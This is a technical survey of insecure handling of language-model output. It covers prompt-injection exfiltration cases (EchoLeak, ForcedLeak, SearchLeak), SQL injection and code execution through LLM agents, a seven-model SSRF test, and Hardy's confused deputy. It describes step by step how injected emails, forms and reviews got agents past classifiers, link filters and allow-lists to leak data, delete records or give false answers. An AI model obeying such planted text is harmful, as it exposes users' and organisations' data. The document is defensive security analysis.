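MITRE's *CWE-150*, a 2006 entry, covers the weakness and traces the attack back to at least 1994. In April 2026 MITRE extended the entry to LLM output after a suggestion from Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA. MITRE rates neutralizing the codes before they reach the terminal as highly effective. It rates removing them from the model's vocabulary as "limited", because an attacker might still get the model to assemble a code from several tokens.

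Developers easily overlook this sink because printing a line of text hardly feels like writing markup. It is also unclear who should fix the problem. In April 2024 a developer asked on a mailing list archived by Openwall (2024) whether every program should remove control characters from what it prints. He doubted that this would scale, but thought that terminals might be unable to fix the problem without false positives.

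Stripping control sequences can also create a security problem. MITRE cites an application that asked users for permission to access a file. It removed the sequences from the filename shown in the dialogue but not from the filename it then used, so a user could approve access to one file and actually give access to another. Printing the sequences visibly would have revealed the difference. This matters for any agent that asks for approval in a terminal.

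### The three questions

CWE-79 describes the DeepSeek fault, and CWE-116 describes the missing encoding more generally. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) maps the whole OWASP category to CWE-116 and CWE-502. CWE-502 concerns rebuilding program objects from untrusted data, which played no part here. CWE-150 describes the terminal version of the fault.

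Encoding the chatbot's output, or sanitizing it where the page needs formatting, would have prevented the script from running. DeepSeek's own change is unknown, so this conclusion rests on how browsers work and on the bank's retest. The fix is narrow enough that the chatbot can still answer every question. Other measures would only have limited the damage. A website can make its session cookie unreadable to scripts, but MITRE cautions that this is not a complete solution. A script that cannot read the cookie can still send requests from the user's session. The bank's page had no content security policy, so nothing stopped the injected script from loading more code from elsewhere.

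After the fix, a hostile document can still make the chatbot give the wrong account number for an invoice, and a customer may send money to that account. Permitted links and images can also carry data out of the conversation. The bank's chatbot could also add payees, and encoding its answers does not restrict that ability.

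## Images that carry data out: EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

A chatbot's answer can leak data without running any script. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, reported to Microsoft that an outsider could obtain an organization's internal data by emailing one of its employees. The employee did not have to click anything. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

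EchoLeak affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions about their work. Before answering, Copilot searches the user's mailbox, files, internal sites and Teams chats, and adds relevant passages to the prompt. Ravia (2025), writing for those who found the vulnerability, explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that the attack could take anything in that prompt, including the chat history and the names of the user and the organization. The prompt holds only part of what the user has permission to open, because Copilot retrieves only what seems relevant to the question.

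Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and published the record on June 11, the same day Aim Labs disclosed the flaw. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said in its advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), that it had fully mitigated the flaw and that nobody had exploited it. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also found no exploitation in a June 14 assessment but judged that an attacker could automate the attack.

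Microsoft scored the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave 7.5. Both scores are based on a serious loss of confidentiality and an attacker who needs no account or help from the user. Microsoft's score is higher because Microsoft also counted a small effect on data integrity and harm beyond the vulnerable component.

In *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public information, Reddy and Gujral (2025) call this the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to extract data from an AI system in production, though "weaponized" is too strong for an attack that only researchers carried out. The route was also already known. On the day of publication, the developer Simon Willison called EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products (Willison, 2025), and Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* describes an image leak that Microsoft fixed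 in June 2023. Ravia's claim to novelty is narrower. In earlier attacks, the user had to direct the chatbot to hostile material, or the attacker could take only certain data. With EchoLeak, the email could sit in the mailbox until an ordinary question led Copilot to retrieve it.

### How a picture's address sends data

A web page usually contains only the addresses of its pictures. To display the page, the browser requests each picture from the server named in its address and sends the rest of the address with the request. Suppose the shop's assistant shows customers a photo of the locker holding their parcel, and the photo's address ends with the locker's number. The server needs that number to find the right photo. If the model wrote the customer's phone number there instead, the server would receive the phone number.

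An attacker who runs the server can read the text in its request log even if no picture comes back and the customer sees a broken image. Microsoft (2025) lists this technique among the known ways to extract data after a prompt injection. A link can carry text in the same way, but the browser sends it only when the customer clicks.

### The barriers that failed, in order

Copilot had several barriers between an outsider's email and an outsider's server. Aim Labs got past them in this order:

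1. A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection. It let the email through because the text read like a message to a human colleague.
2. Copilot put the email into the same prompt as internal material. Nothing there prevented the model from following the outsider's text and applying it to the organization's data.
3. A filter removed outside links and images from the model's answer. Markdown has several notations for them, and the filter recognized only some.
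4. A content security policy (CSP) told the browser to load images only from listed domains. One of these hosted a Teams service that fetched outside addresses on request, and it passed the data on.

Copilot normally lists the sources of its answers, which might have alerted the user, but Aim Labs also got it to leave the email off that list.

Microsoft divides its defenses into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. The classifier is probabilistic, and Ravia thinks it was unlikely to succeed because there are few good examples of real prompt injections to train it on. The link filter and the CSP are deterministic, but their guarantees cover only what their rules describe.

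The link filter failed because it parsed the text differently from the component that displayed the answer, a familiar problem in web security. A filter would be more reliable if it ran after the Markdown was converted to HTML, when every notation for an image has become the same kind of element. DeepSeek applied the same principle when it fixed its chat page by sanitizing Markdown during rendering.

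### Why encoding does not settle the matter

Output encoding would have stopped EchoLeak, because the browser would not have sent a request, but it would also have removed the links and images that Copilot is supposed to show.

Encoding only the text inside the address would not stop the leak. Percent encoding is the correct treatment for a value in a web address, but it ensures that the value reaches the server intact, which is what the attacker wants. A sanitizer that strips scripts would let the image through, because an image element with an ordinary https address contains nothing dangerous to the browser. The harm depends on who receives the request, so the developer has to decide which destinations to allow.

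Microsoft later used something close to full encoding in Copilot's enterprise search, placing answers in a code block so that the browser would treat them as plain text. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) explains that this failed because the page displayed each piece of the answer as the model produced it and added the code block only at the end. By then the browser had already requested any image in the answer. Varonis recommends sanitizing the output as it is displayed instead of afterwards.

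### Allow-lists and domains that relay requests

Developers usually restrict where the browser can send image requests with a CSP whose `img-src` directive lists the permitted sources. The shop could permit its own domain and the server that holds its locker photos. If the assistant's answer then contained an image from any other server, the browser would block the request before any data left.

The list protects the customer only if no outsider can receive what the browser sends to a permitted domain. In 2025, Copilot's list had 29 different entries, including wildcards for all of Teams, SharePoint and Bing. A wildcard permits every service on the domain, including those unrelated to images. The Teams service used in EchoLeak fetched content from any outside address included in a request. The browser allowed the request because it went to Teams. Teams then made a second request to the outsider's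 server, with the stolen text in the address. The browser's policy did not block this request because it does not apply to requests between servers.

This kind of flaw is called server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an outsider gets a server to send a request to an address the outsider chooses. Aim Labs had first found a similar relay in SharePoint, but it worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site.

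Closing the Teams relay would not have closed other relays on Copilot's list of allowed domains. In SearchLeak, which Varonis published in June 2026, the relay was Bing's search by image, which fetches and analyzes a picture from any address it receives. Bing was on Copilot's list at the time of EchoLeak and was among the few domains that Microsoft apparently still allowed after it repaired Bing Chat in 2023. Microsoft wrote in July 2025 that it addresses the general class of a reported problem, including variants, so a second relay in the same product a year later is a notable failure. Varonis advises reviewing every listed domain for services that fetch user-supplied addresses.

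A developer can limit an entry to a particular path, such as the folder with the locker photos, which would exclude a relay elsewhere on the same domain. But the browser ignores the path if it reaches the address through a redirect. W3C calls exhaustive lists "brittle, awkward, and difficult to implement and maintain". That passage is about scripts, but it applies equally to images.

Google has since added a broader control to its browser. Chrome for Developers' *FedCM* (2026) announced in August that Chrome 152 introduces Connection Allowlists, which let a site specify the address patterns it may contact. Chrome for Developers' *Connection Allowlists origin trial* (2026) records that Google gave the spread of generative AI as one reason when it began trials. According to CentralCSP's *Connection-Allowlist*, the list covers images, redirects and links to other pages, whereas a CSP does not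 control where an ordinary link leads. The list would therefore also block a clicked link to a server that isn't on it. It still checks only the browser's connections, so a permitted domain that relays requests would defeat it too.

### ForcedLeak and the expired domain

In ForcedLeak, the allow-list failed because Salesforce no longer controlled one of the domains on it. Noma Labs reported this flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, on July 28, 2025, and made it public on September 25. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) is a repost of Noma's report.

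Many companies use a web form that sends potential customers' inquiries straight into Salesforce's customer database. An outsider could place a prompt injection in the form's description field. When an employee later asked the agent to deal with the inquiry, the agent also followed the injected instructions, looked up other customers' details and put them in an image address. Noma lists contact information, sales plans and years of customer correspondence among the data at risk.

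Salesforce's CSP permitted images from a domain whose registration had lapsed, and Noma bought that domain for $5. The browser then sent the image requests directly to Noma's server, as the policy allowed. Salesforce recovered the domain and, as The Hacker News (2025) reported, released patches that keep its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses.

| | EchoLeak (2025) | ForcedLeak (2025) | SearchLeak (2026) |
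|---|---|---|---|
| How the outsider's text arrived | An email | A web form for inquiries | A link to Copilot's search page |
| What the user did | Asked Copilot a question | Asked the agent to handle the inquiry | Clicked the link |
| Weak entry in the allow-list | Teams, which relayed requests | An expired domain, open to any buyer | Bing, which relayed requests |
| Severity score | 9.3 (Microsoft) | 9.4 (Noma) | 6.5 (Microsoft) |

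An expired domain is easier to deal with than a relay. A company can renew its domains or delete unused entries, and a script can check the registrations every day. Finding a relay requires knowing what every service on a permitted domain does with the requests it receives. Agentforce's new output restriction also relies on a list of trusted addresses, so Salesforce has to maintain that list with the same care.

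Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* quotes Andy Bennett, a security officer at Apollo Information Systems, as saying that indirect prompt injection is "basically cross-site scripting". ForcedLeak does resemble stored XSS in that a stranger's text sat in a database until an employee's action triggered it. But the fix for stored XSS, encoding the text wherever it appears on a page, would not have stopped the attack even if Salesforce had done it perfectly, because the model would still have read the inquiry and written the image address itself.

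### Remote images in email

Email had a milder form of this problem long before chatbots. A sender can include a picture whose address contains a code unique to the recipient. If the recipient's email program loads the picture, the sender learns that the recipient has opened the message, and when. Many email programs therefore block remote images until the user chooses to load them.

The same default in a chatbot would have made EchoLeak require a click. It would also protect more than it does in email, where the sender writes the image's address in advance and can include only what they already know. Copilot's model wrote the address after reading the organization's data, so the address could include that data. But a user who expects a chart in the answer may well click to load it, and few people would notice a customer's details in a long, partly encoded address.

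Some mail services load pictures through their own servers, which hides the reader's location and network address from the sender. In a chatbot, such a server would forward the stolen text just as Teams did. Reddy and Gujral propose preventing this by having the application sign each picture's address and the server refuse any request without a valid signature. This works as long as the application signs only the addresses of pictures it has chosen itself. If it signed every address the model wrote, the server would forward stolen text again.

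### Sending the data and having access to it

The CWE catalogue describes parts of EchoLeak better than the whole. Microsoft first classified it as CWE-77, command injection, as INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) still shows, and later changed this to CWE-74, the broader injection entry. Microsoft chose CWE-77 again for SearchLeak, according to its *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). Both entries concern how the outsider's text took control of the model, and neither would lead a developer to check where images come from. MITRE's closer matches for sending the data out are CWE-201, which covers sensitive information in data that a program transmits, and CWE-918, which covers SSRF.

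Reddy and Gujral assign the steps to different OWASP categories. They classify the outside link in the answer as insecure output handling, which fits because the page acted on an address that nobody had adequately checked. They classify the retrieval of the outsider's email as excessive agency. This is more doubtful, because employees want Copilot to read mail from customers and suppliers, and it needs the permission to do that.

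The established fix is to restrict which images the page loads. If Copilot's page had loaded no images from addresses written by the model, or only from domains that neither relay requests nor belong to strangers, the browser would not have automatically sent data to the attacker. The fix is narrow, because Copilot could still have answered every question in text. The automatic sending was therefore a conventional fault in how the application handled output.

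Reddy and Gujral reach a similar result when they rate eight defenses against each step of the attack. They expect a strict CSP, a list of permitted addresses, signed image addresses and human approval to stop the automatic leak. They ran no experiments, so these ratings are predictions. They also report that Microsoft now strips certain links and images from incoming outside content, but this would not stop a model from composing its own image address.

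With the images blocked, Copilot would still read a stranger's email alongside confidential files and might still follow instructions in it. Ravia considers this the core of the flaw and calls it an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text makes the model draw on trusted data without the user's consent. He compares the model to a setuid program, which on Unix runs with its owner's privileges no matter who starts it. He also describes the violation as a breach of least privilege, but he means the email's privilege, and conventional access control gives permissions to users and programs, not to text. Copilot itself had no more access than the employee using it.

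Ravia writes that no setting available to administrators could have prevented the attack. Microsoft points out that organizations can label sensitive files and keep Copilot from summarizing them. Both can be right, since labels reduce how much data could leak but don't protect unlabeled files or the chat history.

Reddy and Gujral would go further and have Copilot answer only from internal sources by default, adding outside material when the user asks for it. The hostile email and the confidential files would then rarely appear in the same prompt. They still would when an employee asked whether a supplier's offer fits the project's budget, an ordinary request that requires both outside and internal material. To allow that request safely, the system would have to track where each piece of data came from, as the CaMeL design does.

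Willison argues that the only reliable defense is to remove one of three conditions: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, or a way to send data out. He thinks the last is usually the easiest to remove. That is plausible for a chatbot that only displays answers, because the developer can list the few ways a page contacts other servers. Removing every way to send data out becomes harder with each tool the model can call. Microsoft notes that an agent able to write to a public code repository could leak data there, and that even the choice of whether to call a tool can signal a single bit to someone who can observe the effect.

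Narrow tools can leak data too. In 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had found a hole in Claude's tool for fetching web pages, which Anthropic had designed to prevent such leaks. In April of that year, the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) recorded further flaws in Salesforce's Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio that let outsiders extract company data through public forms. Both companies released patches.

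## Database queries and code written by the model

Encoding works on a web page because the developer can treat the model's answer only as text to read. The developer can do the same with a database only if they write the query themselves.

Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant about order 4711. The developer has written the query in advance, with placeholders for two values:

`SELECT status FROM orders WHERE order_number = ? AND customer_id = ?`

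The model supplies the order number, and the server takes the customer's ID from the login. If a hostile delivery note led the model to supply SQL instead, the database would treat the SQL as an order number and find no matching order.

Now suppose the customer asks which of their orders arrived late. The developer has no query for that, so the application lets the model write one:

`SELECT order_number FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 17 AND delivered > promised`

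When the model writes the whole query, a placeholder has no fixed statement to protect. The server could still have the database prepare the query, but that wouldn't make a hostile query safe. If the model leaves out the condition on the customer, the database returns everyone's late orders. If the model writes a command to delete the table, the database runs it as long as the account has permission. Escaping doesn't help either, because the application needs the database to execute this text.

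OWASP's advice to use prepared statements for every database operation involving LLM output covers only cases where the model supplies values to a fixed query. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian likewise argue that prepared statements remain necessary for values but are insufficient when the model generates the query's structure.

Even the developer's fixed query needs its second placeholder. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a public report of a chatbot that looked up any order number a visitor gave it, without checking whose order it was. The numbers followed a predictable pattern, and the chatbot disclosed other customers' email and delivery addresses. A prepared statement alone would not have prevented this, because it would have treated each number as data and still returned the same records.

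### SQL injection through a chatbot

*From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the model writes the whole query. The paper first circulated in 2023 and its models are now old, but the experiment isolates the problem well because the model was the only safeguard.

The researchers tested one framework, LangChain, a library of ready-made parts for LLM applications. On a small job-listing site, LangChain gave the model the user's question and a description of the database, ran the query the model wrote, and had the model turn the result into an answer. A simple version, called a chain, ran one query per question, while an agent could run several. LangChain's database account could read and change every table. The researchers ran each of seven attacks 30 times with OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

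With LangChain's default prompt, users could delete a table, change someone's phone number or list everybody's details just by asking the chatbot. The researchers then added rules to the prompt, telling the model only to read data and to show users only their own. These rules stopped crude attempts, but more elaborate ones succeeded every time. The server included the logged-in user's identity in the prompt but left the model to write the condition restricting the query to that user. When a user claimed in the chat to be somebody else, the model wrote the query for that person.

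Two further attacks were indirect, using text in a job posting that the chatbot read while answering another user. The first made the chatbot falsely answer that there were no jobs, and it worked in every attempt with the chain and 60% of attempts with the agent. The second made the agent change a third person's email address in the database, which could let the attacker take over that person's account. It worked only with the agent because it required more than one query.

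Pedro and colleagues repeated the attacks on six other models: GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 2, Vicuna, Guanaco and Tulu. Guanaco and Tulu made too many mistakes to work as agents. The other four were vulnerable to every attack, except that the researchers could not reproduce the change of email address on GPT-4. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the address, but then revealed it in the answer or kept repeating the update. GPT-4 was the most robust and required the most complex prompts.

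The researchers then tried four defenses on an online bookshop to which they had added a chatbot.

| Defense | How it works | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only account | The database refuses changes through the chatbot's connection | Deleting tables, changing records, replacing the email address |
| Query rewriting | Ordinary code replaces each sensitive table in the query with a subquery that contains only the user's own rows | Listing all users' details, reading data as somebody else |
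| Preloading | The application puts the user's own data in the prompt, so the chatbot need not query for it | Listing all users' details, reading data as somebody else |
| A second model as guard | It checks query results for injected prompts before the first model reads them | The false answer about jobs, replacing the email address |

Together, the defenses stopped all seven attacks. The researchers had designed these attacks themselves, so the test shows that each defense works but not that the set covers every attack. The read-only account prevents changes to the data regardless of what query the model writes. Preloading is weaker than the table suggests, because it protects other users' data only if the chatbot also loses access to the database table that holds it. Pedro and colleagues call the guard a partial mitigation because it is also vulnerable to prompt injection. The guard added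 about 0.4 seconds per question, compared with about two milliseconds for query rewriting.

Only the guard stopped the false answer about jobs. That attack needed no forbidden query, because the chatbot was supposed to read job postings.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried similar prompts on newer models in 2026 without success. They did not try to improve the prompts, since their experiment had another purpose. Their result shows that simple wordings from 2023 had stopped working, but newer models may still write unsafe queries.

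### Frameworks that run the model's code

*Generative AI Models* (2024) describes a website for difficult calculations that has a model write a program for each problem and then runs it, so someone who controls the wording of the problem may also control the program. Security engineers call this remote code execution, which means that an outsider gets a server to run code of their choice.

In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (2023), Liu, Deng and colleagues looked for this flaw in 11 Python frameworks. Their tool, LLMSmith, starts at functions that execute text as code and traces their callers backward until it reaches a function that accepts user input. It found 51 such paths, which the researchers then checked by hand.

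The researchers reported 20 vulnerabilities. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, and one allowed reading and writing files. All 20 were in ten of the eleven frameworks. The other framework, Auto-GPT, ran the model's code in containers, which separate a program from the rest of the machine. The researchers received 13 CVE identifiers, and their table also includes a fourteenth for a flaw others had found first. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian give the number as 11, which does not match the paper.

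An attacker could exploit 17 of the 20 vulnerabilities through a prompt alone. In 11 of those 17, the framework ran the code without checking it. In five, the framework's developers had built their own sandbox, an environment meant to restrict what code can reach, but it failed to contain the code. In the last, the developers had already fixed the vulnerable function, but code could bypass the fix through a third-party library.

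The home-made sandboxes failed for the familiar reason that a list of restrictions inside the language has to anticipate every route to a forbidden function, and Python offers many. PandasAI, for example, restricted which keywords and functions the code could use. A container or a separate machine avoids this problem because its isolation does not depend on how the code is written.

The researchers also tested 51 applications that seemed likely to use such functions. They got 16 to run their code and one to run an injected database query. In 14 cases they could take lasting control of the server, and in four they could obtain full administrator rights. Two of those four were already running as administrator, which violates the principle of least privilege.

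The 34 applications that withstood the attacks were not necessarily secure. Thirteen did not work properly and ten could not run code. Excluding those 23, the attacks succeeded on 17 of 28 applications. Only two applications had a defense against code execution, which was to run the code in the user's own browser. Because the researchers chose applications that were likely to be vulnerable, these figures do not show how common the flaw is among LLM applications in general.

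### Code execution that the agent did not need

*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Fengyu Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 popular open-source agents for taint-style vulnerabilities, in which untrusted input reaches a sensitive operation without sufficient checks.

The tool AgentFuzz uses fuzzing, which means feeding a program many generated inputs and observing its behavior. Random characters would be useless against an agent that expects ordinary language, so AgentFuzz has a model write requests that should lead the agent to a particular component. It then measures how close each request came to the sensitive operation and revises the most promising ones.

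The code of the 20 agents contained 828 calls to sensitive functions. AgentFuzz found 34 vulnerabilities in 14 agents, and the researchers confirmed that all 34 were exploitable. In 14 cases they needed prompt injection to get past the model's refusals or the developer's instructions, and in five they had to escape a sandbox. The vulnerabilities had received 23 CVE identifiers, although one passage in the paper gives 27.

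LLMSmith found only ten of these vulnerabilities in the same agents and raised 332 false alarms. One reason is that a path through the code does not prove that a user can control the data passed along it. Fengyu Liu and colleagues also checked 83 of the places that AgentFuzz had judged safe. In 78, users could not control the input, and in four, strict checks protected the function. The last was a vulnerability that AgentFuzz had missed, similar to second-order SQL injection, in which the agent stored hostile text during one exchange and executed it in the next. If the sample is typical, AgentFuzz missed about ten vulnerabilities, but an estimate based on one case is weak.

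Several of the vulnerable components did not need to execute code. One document search tool passed part of the model's text to a function that runs Python. A calculator only needs to handle arithmetic, so the researchers recommend a function that evaluates only mathematical expressions. The developers of one agent, Bisheng, had protected such a function by accepting only certain numbers. These are ordinary code-injection flaws, and the usual fixes do not stop the agent from doing its job.

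Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a similar case in a server that connects models to Amazon's cloud. The server offered a tool for running the cloud's commands but passed the model's text to a shell, which would also run other commands. Running the cloud program directly, without a shell, would have removed the vulnerability and kept the tool useful.

According to Fengyu Liu and colleagues, developers of traditional applications usually enforce security limits in code, while agent developers tend to put them in the prompt. For example, the developers of TaskWeaver, a Microsoft agent, instructed the model to reject requests with security risks. Some developers ran code in containers but left sensitive functions in other components, such as the one that extracts the next action from the model's reply.

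Later studies have found more of these flaws. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TaintP2X*, traced model output through 75 open-source projects, whose developers confirmed seven vulnerabilities and fixed five. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) collects 116 vulnerabilities in LLM-based systems and their surrounding software to test automated repair. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) interprets the earlier findings as evidence that LLMs are a new source of untrusted input for existing sinks.

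### One application, seven models

To find out how much depends on the model, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built an application called TicketOracle and ran it with seven different models. Its agent answers questions about concerts using one tool, which requests any web address the model supplies and returns the response. The same machine also runs an administrative service that can list and delete users. The agent can reach this service, although outsiders can't connect to it directly, because it accepts connections only from its own machine.

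The flaw is server-side request forgery, not SQL injection, but the developer faces the same choice as with a query. The tool needed only a concert's identifier, but the application let the model write the whole address.

In four of the five scenarios, the attacker used the chat to try to make the agent:

- find out whether a service was running on the machine
- read users' personal details
- delete a user or event and report the result
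- change data through an address that returns an empty response

In the fifth scenario, the attacker planted instructions in a concert review, which the agent read when another user asked about the concert. The researchers tested it with a plain prompt and with a hardened one that listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. The table gives the number of successful attacks in ten trials, run in April 2026. The first four result columns are for the plain prompt.

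| Model | Find a service | Read user details | Delete and report | Change with empty response | Planted review, plain prompt | Planted review, hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
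| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The application had the same vulnerability in every row, so the differences come from the models. A developer who switched from GPT-5.2 to Llama to save money could expose the administrative service without changing the application's own code.

The models' refusals also did not match how harmful the requests were. GPT-oss never disclosed the users' details but carried out the deletion in all ten trials. Gemini did so too, but it never made the change when the response would be empty, even though the effect on the data was the same.

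The hardened prompt blocked all the direct attacks on every model. It did not stop the attack through the planted review on Llama, because no code enforced the list of addresses. That attack succeeded ten times, up from six with the original prompt. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian attribute the rise to the hardening, but they also changed the review for the hardened version, adding a false notice that the list had been extended. Either change could explain the rise.

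The trials were not independent, because the researchers ran each set of ten in a single conversation. Claude's refusals, for instance, became shorter as the requests continued. Ten successes or ten failures in a row are therefore weaker evidence than they would be from separate conversations.

If the tool had accepted only a concert's identifier and built the address itself, no model could have used it to reach the administrative service. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend this design, along with a login for the service and network rules that block internal addresses.

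### Limiting what a query can reach

Developers can often avoid model-written queries by preparing fixed query templates. The model chooses a template and supplies the values, so prepared statements work again. The shop could add a template for late orders. But the assistant can't answer a question that has no template, which may be acceptable for customer service but not for an analyst exploring sales data.

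If the model has to write the query, a read-only account prevents it from changing anything. Pedro and colleagues suggest giving the application a read-only database connection for the chatbot and a second connection with full permissions for everything else. This protects the data from alteration but not from disclosure. A read-only query can also be demanding enough to slow the database for everyone, so the account's queries need a time limit.

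A restricted view, which is a stored query that the database presents as a table, reduces what the account can read. The shop could create a view with order numbers, dates and delivery status, and give the chatbot access to it but not to the underlying table with addresses and payment details. No query written by the model could then reach those columns.

Protecting customers from one another still requires a row-level rule. Query rewriting, which Pedro and colleagues tested, is one way to apply it. The model's query about late orders would run on only customer 17's orders, so the result would be the same even if the model left out the condition on the customer. However, the rewriting code has to parse SQL exactly as the database does, or it may miss a table, much as Copilot's filter missed some notations for links.

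Some databases, including PostgreSQL, can enforce row-level rules themselves, which avoids this mismatch. Ordinary code must still pass the logged-in customer's identity to the database, and the model's query must not be able to change it.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also recommend parsing each query and rejecting those that do anything except read from permitted tables. This is useful as a second layer because, unlike a filter for hostile wording, it checks what the query would do. However, a permitted query may still return the wrong person's data if no row-level rule applies.

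### Sandboxes for generated code

A sandbox likewise limits what a program written by the model can do. Tong Liu and colleagues recommend running the model's code with minimal permissions and using the operating system to restrict the functions and resources available to the code. Developers can also run it on a separate cloud service built for sandboxing.

A poorly configured container can let code escape. Before the LLMSmith audit, other researchers had found that code in Auto-GPT's container could do so by overwriting a configuration file. Many applications also keep the API key billed for their use of the model where any program they run can read it, so an attacker could steal the key without escaping the container. Code that can reach the database or the internet can do further damage. A sandbox for calculating an average from one file needs access only to that file.

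Code written by the model also needs limits on computing time and memory. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* reports 36 vulnerabilities, across 16 of 20 agents, that could let an attacker exhaust the system's resources. A program can exhaust them without reading any secret or leaving its container.

Running the model's code in the user's browser, as two of the applications in the LLMSmith audit did, protects the server, but it makes the first visit slow and supports fewer Python libraries. Part of the risk also moves to the user, unless the code runs on a separate domain from the chat page.

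### Where the two OWASP categories meet

Read-only accounts, row-level rules and sandboxes limit the permissions with which the database or server runs the model's text, but they do not make the text itself safe. Prepared statements, OWASP's remedy for improper output handling, do not help when the model writes the whole query, because there is no fixed query to bind values to. The application then depends on restricted permissions, a remedy for excessive agency.

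The CWE catalogue describes most of these faults. CWE-89, the entry for SQL injection, applies when an application pastes a value from the model into its own query, and CWE-94 applies when a calculator runs text as Python. If the application is meant to run the model's queries or programs, the fault is in what it allows them to do, not in running them. CWE-250, on unnecessary privileges, fits the chatbot that could delete tables and the applications that ran as administrator. CWE-862, on missing authorization, fits the chatbot that showed strangers' orders.

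The established fixes would have prevented the damage in most of these cases. Binding a value in a query and replacing a Python evaluator with a calculator are narrow repairs, so they are good evidence that the flaw is an old one. A read-only account is the right remedy for the deletions, but like any limit on privileges, it is weaker evidence that the flaw is old.

Even after these fixes, a planted job posting can make the chatbot say there are no jobs, and a sandboxed program can return a wrong figure. Row-level rules help little when the user's work requires access to everyone's records. A sales analyst's assistant may need to read every customer's orders, and text written by one of those customers could influence which orders it reads and what it does with them.

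## Hardy's compiler and the language model as confused deputies

The sales analyst's assistant would pass any permission check, because the analyst may read every customer's orders. It would pass even if it were using that access for a customer whose text it had read, rather than for the analyst. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the same problem with an ordinary compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. The problem arose about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

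### How a customer overwrote the billing file

1. Tymshare kept the compiler in a system directory called SYSX. A customer who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output.
2. The staff later wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so they made the compiler record them in a file called STAT, also in SYSX.
3. To let the compiler write to STAT, they gave it a "home files license", which allowed a program to write to any file in its own directory.
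4. SYSX also contained BILL, the file with the billing information.
5. A customer learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output.
6. The compiler passed the name to the operating system. The license covered BILL, so the operating system allowed the write, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

The compiler had authority from two sources. Customers lent it their permissions by running it, and Tymshare gave it the license. Its programmers meant it to write debugging output with the customer's permissions and statistics with the license. But a request to open a file contained only the file's name, so the compiler had no way to specify which authority it was using, a condition called ambient authority.

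Hardy considers several checks the compiler could have made. Rejecting every file outside the customer's directory would have blocked legitimate uses. Rejecting every file in SYSX would have blocked people who had permission to write there. SYSX also did not exist when the programmers wrote that part of the compiler. Rejecting BILL by name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and the compiler would have needed an update whenever Tymshare added another.

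Least privilege would have solved only part of the problem. The compiler needed to write to STAT, but its license covered the whole directory, which OWASP would call excessive permissions. A license for STAT alone would have protected the billing file, but a customer could still have named STAT and overwritten the statistics, even though the compiler had only the permission its job required. Least privilege limits the damage a confused deputy can do, but it does not stop the deputy from using its remaining permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them.

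Tymshare then added a system call that let the compiler specify whether to use the customer's authority or its own. A request to write to BILL with the customer's authority would fail. However, some programs needed more than two authorities, and files were not the only things that needed protection. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

### Naming a file and granting access in one act

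Hardy's remedy is to give the compiler capabilities instead of file names. Tymshare gives the compiler a capability for STAT, and the customer gives it one for the debugging output file. The compiler writes the statistics through Tymshare's capability and the debugging output through the customer's. Customers cannot pass a capability for BILL because they don't have one, and typing the file's name grants no access.

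| File the customer chooses for debugging output | License for all of SYSX | License for STAT only | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's own file | The compiler writes to it | The compiler writes to it | The compiler writes to it |
| BILL | The compiler overwrites the billing information | The operating system refuses | The customer has no capability to pass |
| STAT | The compiler overwrites the statistics | The compiler overwrites the statistics | The customer has no capability to pass |

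Today's operating systems can do something similar. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, uses a Unix file descriptor, a handle to an open file. A small launcher program with limited authority opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler. If the launcher has only the customer's permissions and the customer names BILL, the operating system refuses to open the file, so the compiler never receives a descriptor for it.

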